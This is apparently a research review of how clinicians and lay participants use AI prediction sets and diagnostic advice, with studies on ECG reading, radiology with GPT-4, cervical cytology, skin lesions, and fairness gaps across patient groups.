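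When the single proposal was wrong, the cardiology trainees accepted it 31% of the time and the other trainees 42%. Both groups were most accurate overall when they chose from a list of four diagnoses. But the experiment favoured the list, which always contained the right diagnosis, while the single proposal was right only half the time. Trainees who guessed from the list would get about 25% right, but without advice they had to write a diagnosis themselves. They had also seen every trace twice before.

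A single proposal made trainees more confident in the readings they got right. Their average confidence in these readings, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.95 to 8.17 for cardiology trainees and from 6.96 to 7.36 for trainees in other specialties. With four proposals they were somewhat less confident, but their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was still only 0.23 for the cardiology trainees, so a confident reading was not much more likely to be right.

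### Five diagnoses or one explained answer?

In a larger experiment, a list helped radiologists little. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 radiologists in the United States who averaged 13.6 years of experience. Each radiologist read 20 real cases and typed a diagnosis for each one. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

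| Advice | How often the advice was right | Gain over no help, in points (95% range) | Radiologists who followed it when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% (first diagnosis) |
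| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step answer was clearly better than no help, and it beat the list by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists could check the reasoning and reject it when it was poor. A list of five options may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

The comparison put the list at a disadvantage, however, because its five diagnoses included the right one no more often than the single explained answer was right. A radiologist with the list had to pick the right name out of five every time just to match someone who copied the explained answer. The step-by-step format still did best when the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But in the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists with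 lists were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for those with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% for those with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% for those without help.

The 80% figure for following wrong advice is also based on few cases. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong for seven of the 20 patients and the explained answer was wrong for four, so the percentages are partly based on different patients.

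This was a top-k list, so its length didn't reflect the model's uncertainty, and the ranking made the first diagnosis easy to adopt. The result therefore doesn't contradict the ECG study, which compared sets with single diagnoses. Explanations helped in both experiments, and a display could combine a short calibrated set with a careful argument for each diagnosis in it. The radiologists might have done better by copying the model, which on its own was more accurate than any of the four groups.

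### The other labels in the set

Coverage measures only whether a prediction set contains the right diagnosis, so a set that also contains two absurd diagnoses counts the same as one with two sensible alternatives. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) checked the other labels in the prediction sets against experts' opinions.

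The researchers used cervical smears from women in rural Kenya. Four experts each gave one label to each of 438 small test images: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact (a flaw in the image or slide). The majority opinion served as the true label. The researchers built prediction sets with three conformal methods for each of three neural networks. The table shows one network, ResNet-18, at a 95% target.

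| Method | Coverage | Average set size | Share of the set's labels that an expert had given | Share of the experts' labels that were in the set | Sets identical to the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score, 1 − p | 92% | 1.69 | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| APS | 96% | 2.08 | 72% | 76% | 29% |
| RAPS | 98% | 2.21 | 69% | 78% | 27% |

RAPS had the highest coverage, but on average 31% of the labels in its sets were ones none of the four experts had chosen. Across all methods, networks and targets, only about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly. The number of labels in a set sometimes matched the experts' number more often than the labels themselves matched. For 93% of the images, the APS sets in the table had as many labels as the experts had used, but they had the same labels for only 29%.

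Any prediction set with more than one label includes incorrect ones, because only one label is true. If sets average 2.21 labels and contain the true label 98% of the time, about 44% of all the labels shown are true (0.98/2.21). Doctors need the other labels to be reasonable possibilities, but the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that they are. A doctor who has heard that the sets are "98% reliable" may order tests for a condition that no specialist would suspect.

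The experts' labels are an imperfect standard of what is reasonable, though. Each expert could give only one label per image, so an expert who wrote "low-grade" may well have considered "high-grade" too. The experts also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.32), and a fifth expert might have chosen a label that none of the four chose. To find out which labels are implausible, researchers would have to ask experts to rule labels out. A developer could then report the share of implausible labels next to the coverage.

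Hagos and colleagues also tested whether sets get longer when an image is unlike anything in the training data. They gave the networks images of bone marrow, and the sets got longer for only one of the three networks. A short set therefore doesn't guarantee that the image is the kind the system was built for.

### Who benefits from the sets?

Prediction sets can raise average accuracy and still help much more with some people's cases than with others'. Cresswell and colleagues call this disparate impact. They measured it in their experiment, in which 600 members of the public identified people's occupations and emotions from photographs, biographies and recordings. The groups they compared were made up of the people in this material, who correspond to patients rather than doctors.

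For each task, some participants had no help, some saw prediction sets built with a single cut-off for all groups, and some saw sets built with a separate cut-off for each group, which makes coverage more equal across groups. All the prediction sets had a 90% coverage target. Each cell in the table gives the result for the single cut-off, then for the separate cut-offs.

| Task and groups | Largest gap in coverage, in points | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of largest to smallest benefit |
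|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, four age categories | 11.4 / 2.6 | 0.75 / 3.16 | 1.26 / 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, women and men | 2.7 / 0.0 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 1.12 / 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording, women and men | 3.9 / 0.6 | 0.07 / 0.71 | 1.01 / 1.28 |

The last column compares odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. With separate cut-offs, sets raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people. The ratio between these two effects is 1.37/0.91, or 1.51, while equal benefits would give 1. The drop for older people was not statistically clear, but the ratio rose on all three tasks when coverage became more equal.

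Cresswell and colleagues had predicted this result. The model was least accurate on photographs of older people, so equalising coverage makes the sets for older people longer and the sets for younger people shorter. Users do better with short sets, so the group the model already handled best gains the most.

The researchers therefore recommend equalising set size, or the share of sets with a single label. Across their tasks and methods, larger gaps between groups in either measure were associated with larger gaps in benefit, while gaps in coverage were not. But no participants saw sets designed to equalise size between groups, so the recommendation is based on a correlation. One result also conflicts with the recommendation. Another method, which fixes the average size over all cases, produced sets of almost identical average size for women's and men's biographies (a gap of 0.01 labels),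 but the ratio of benefits was still 1.34, about the same as with separate cut-offs.

### A follow-up with language models in place of people

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, tested more methods by having language models make the decisions. Cresswell is a co-author, so the study isn't an independent replication. It repeated the three tasks and added a fourth, predicting people's income bracket, with groups defined by race. On all four tasks, methods with more equal coverage tended to produce less equal benefits, while methods with more equal set sizes tended to produce more equal benefits.

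The method they favour computes a separate cut-off for each cluster of labels, such as occupations that are similarly hard to recognise, and applies the same cut-offs to everyone, whatever their group. It balanced accuracy and equal benefits well. Another method, which limits the size of the sets, also did well on equality, but it improved accuracy less, which makes its equal benefits less valuable. Its sets were also longer, averaging 3.50 labels on the photographs, compared with 2.62 for a single cut-off.

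Results from the language models matched those from people on which method was less fair, but not on how much less fair it was. For recordings, separate cut-offs raised the ratio from 1.01 to 1.28 among people and from 1.11 to 1.79 among language models. For biographies, the ratio rose from 1.12 to 1.33 among people but only from 1.07 to 1.08 among language models. The researchers had only three human comparisons, and the language models would match the direction of all three by chance one time in eight. They present the approach as a cheap first screening that can show where experiments with people are most needed, at as little as $1 for 60,000 answers.

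### Skin conditions and groups of patients

Equalising set size could be dangerous in medicine if a developer did it by removing labels from the sets of the group with harder cases, because those sets would then miss more diseases. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses classical relations between entropy and error to explain when large sets may be unavoidable. If photographs of one group of patients contain less information about their disease, no cut-off can give that group equally short sets without missing more diagnoses.

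Marginal coverage can hide missed diagnoses too. Mehrtens and colleagues met their overall coverage target on a standard collection of skin images. But coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer.

There is less evidence on groups of patients. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) built prediction sets for two collections of skin images, one mostly of white patients and one of Asian patients. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 80% of the time. For each condition, they measured how often the right answer was among the two most probable labels in the set. This was 80% to 100% for both sexes and all three age bands in the mostly white collection, and roughly 70% to 90% in the Asian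 collection.

This difference can't be attributed to ethnicity, because the first collection has eight conditions and the second has twelve, and their photographs come from different sources. The measure also differs from coverage, since a set can contain the right condition in third place. An 80% target allows the sets to miss the right diagnosis in one case out of five, which is a lot for skin cancer.

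*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) compared a single calibration for everyone with a separate one for each of six skin types, using images of 114 conditions. Separate calibration needs enough labelled patients of every skin type, and Kladny and colleagues worry that inexperienced clinicians will calibrate with too few.

### Testing doctors or testing sets

The skin and cervical-cell researchers measured only the software's output. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show an image for which the model ranked one skin cancer first, at 43.9%, and the correct diagnosis, another skin cancer, second, at 42.5%. They argue that the set would lead a human expert to consider the second diagnosis. That is plausible, but no dermatologist used the set to make a decision. A doctor might just as easily choose the first diagnosis listed, as many radiologists did with their lists.

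Much of the medical literature on conformal prediction does not include prospective testing, which means testing on new patients as they arrive. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, a review of clinical prediction that left out image analysis, found 14 relevant papers by April 2021. In a later study of prostate cancer, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, the researchers acknowledge that they had not tested their system prospectively.

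*Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12‐Lead ECGs*, by Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues, describes a system for detecting heart attacks before patients reach hospital. The system sorts ECGs into high risk, low risk and uncertain, and the researchers calibrated it on a public collection of 21,799 traces to keep errors below 10%. An ambulance crew that sees "uncertain" still has to decide where to take the patient and how quickly. If crews treat it as "probably fine", patients could come to harm even if the system's error rate stays below 10%. Only a trial with crews or doctors can show how they would respond.
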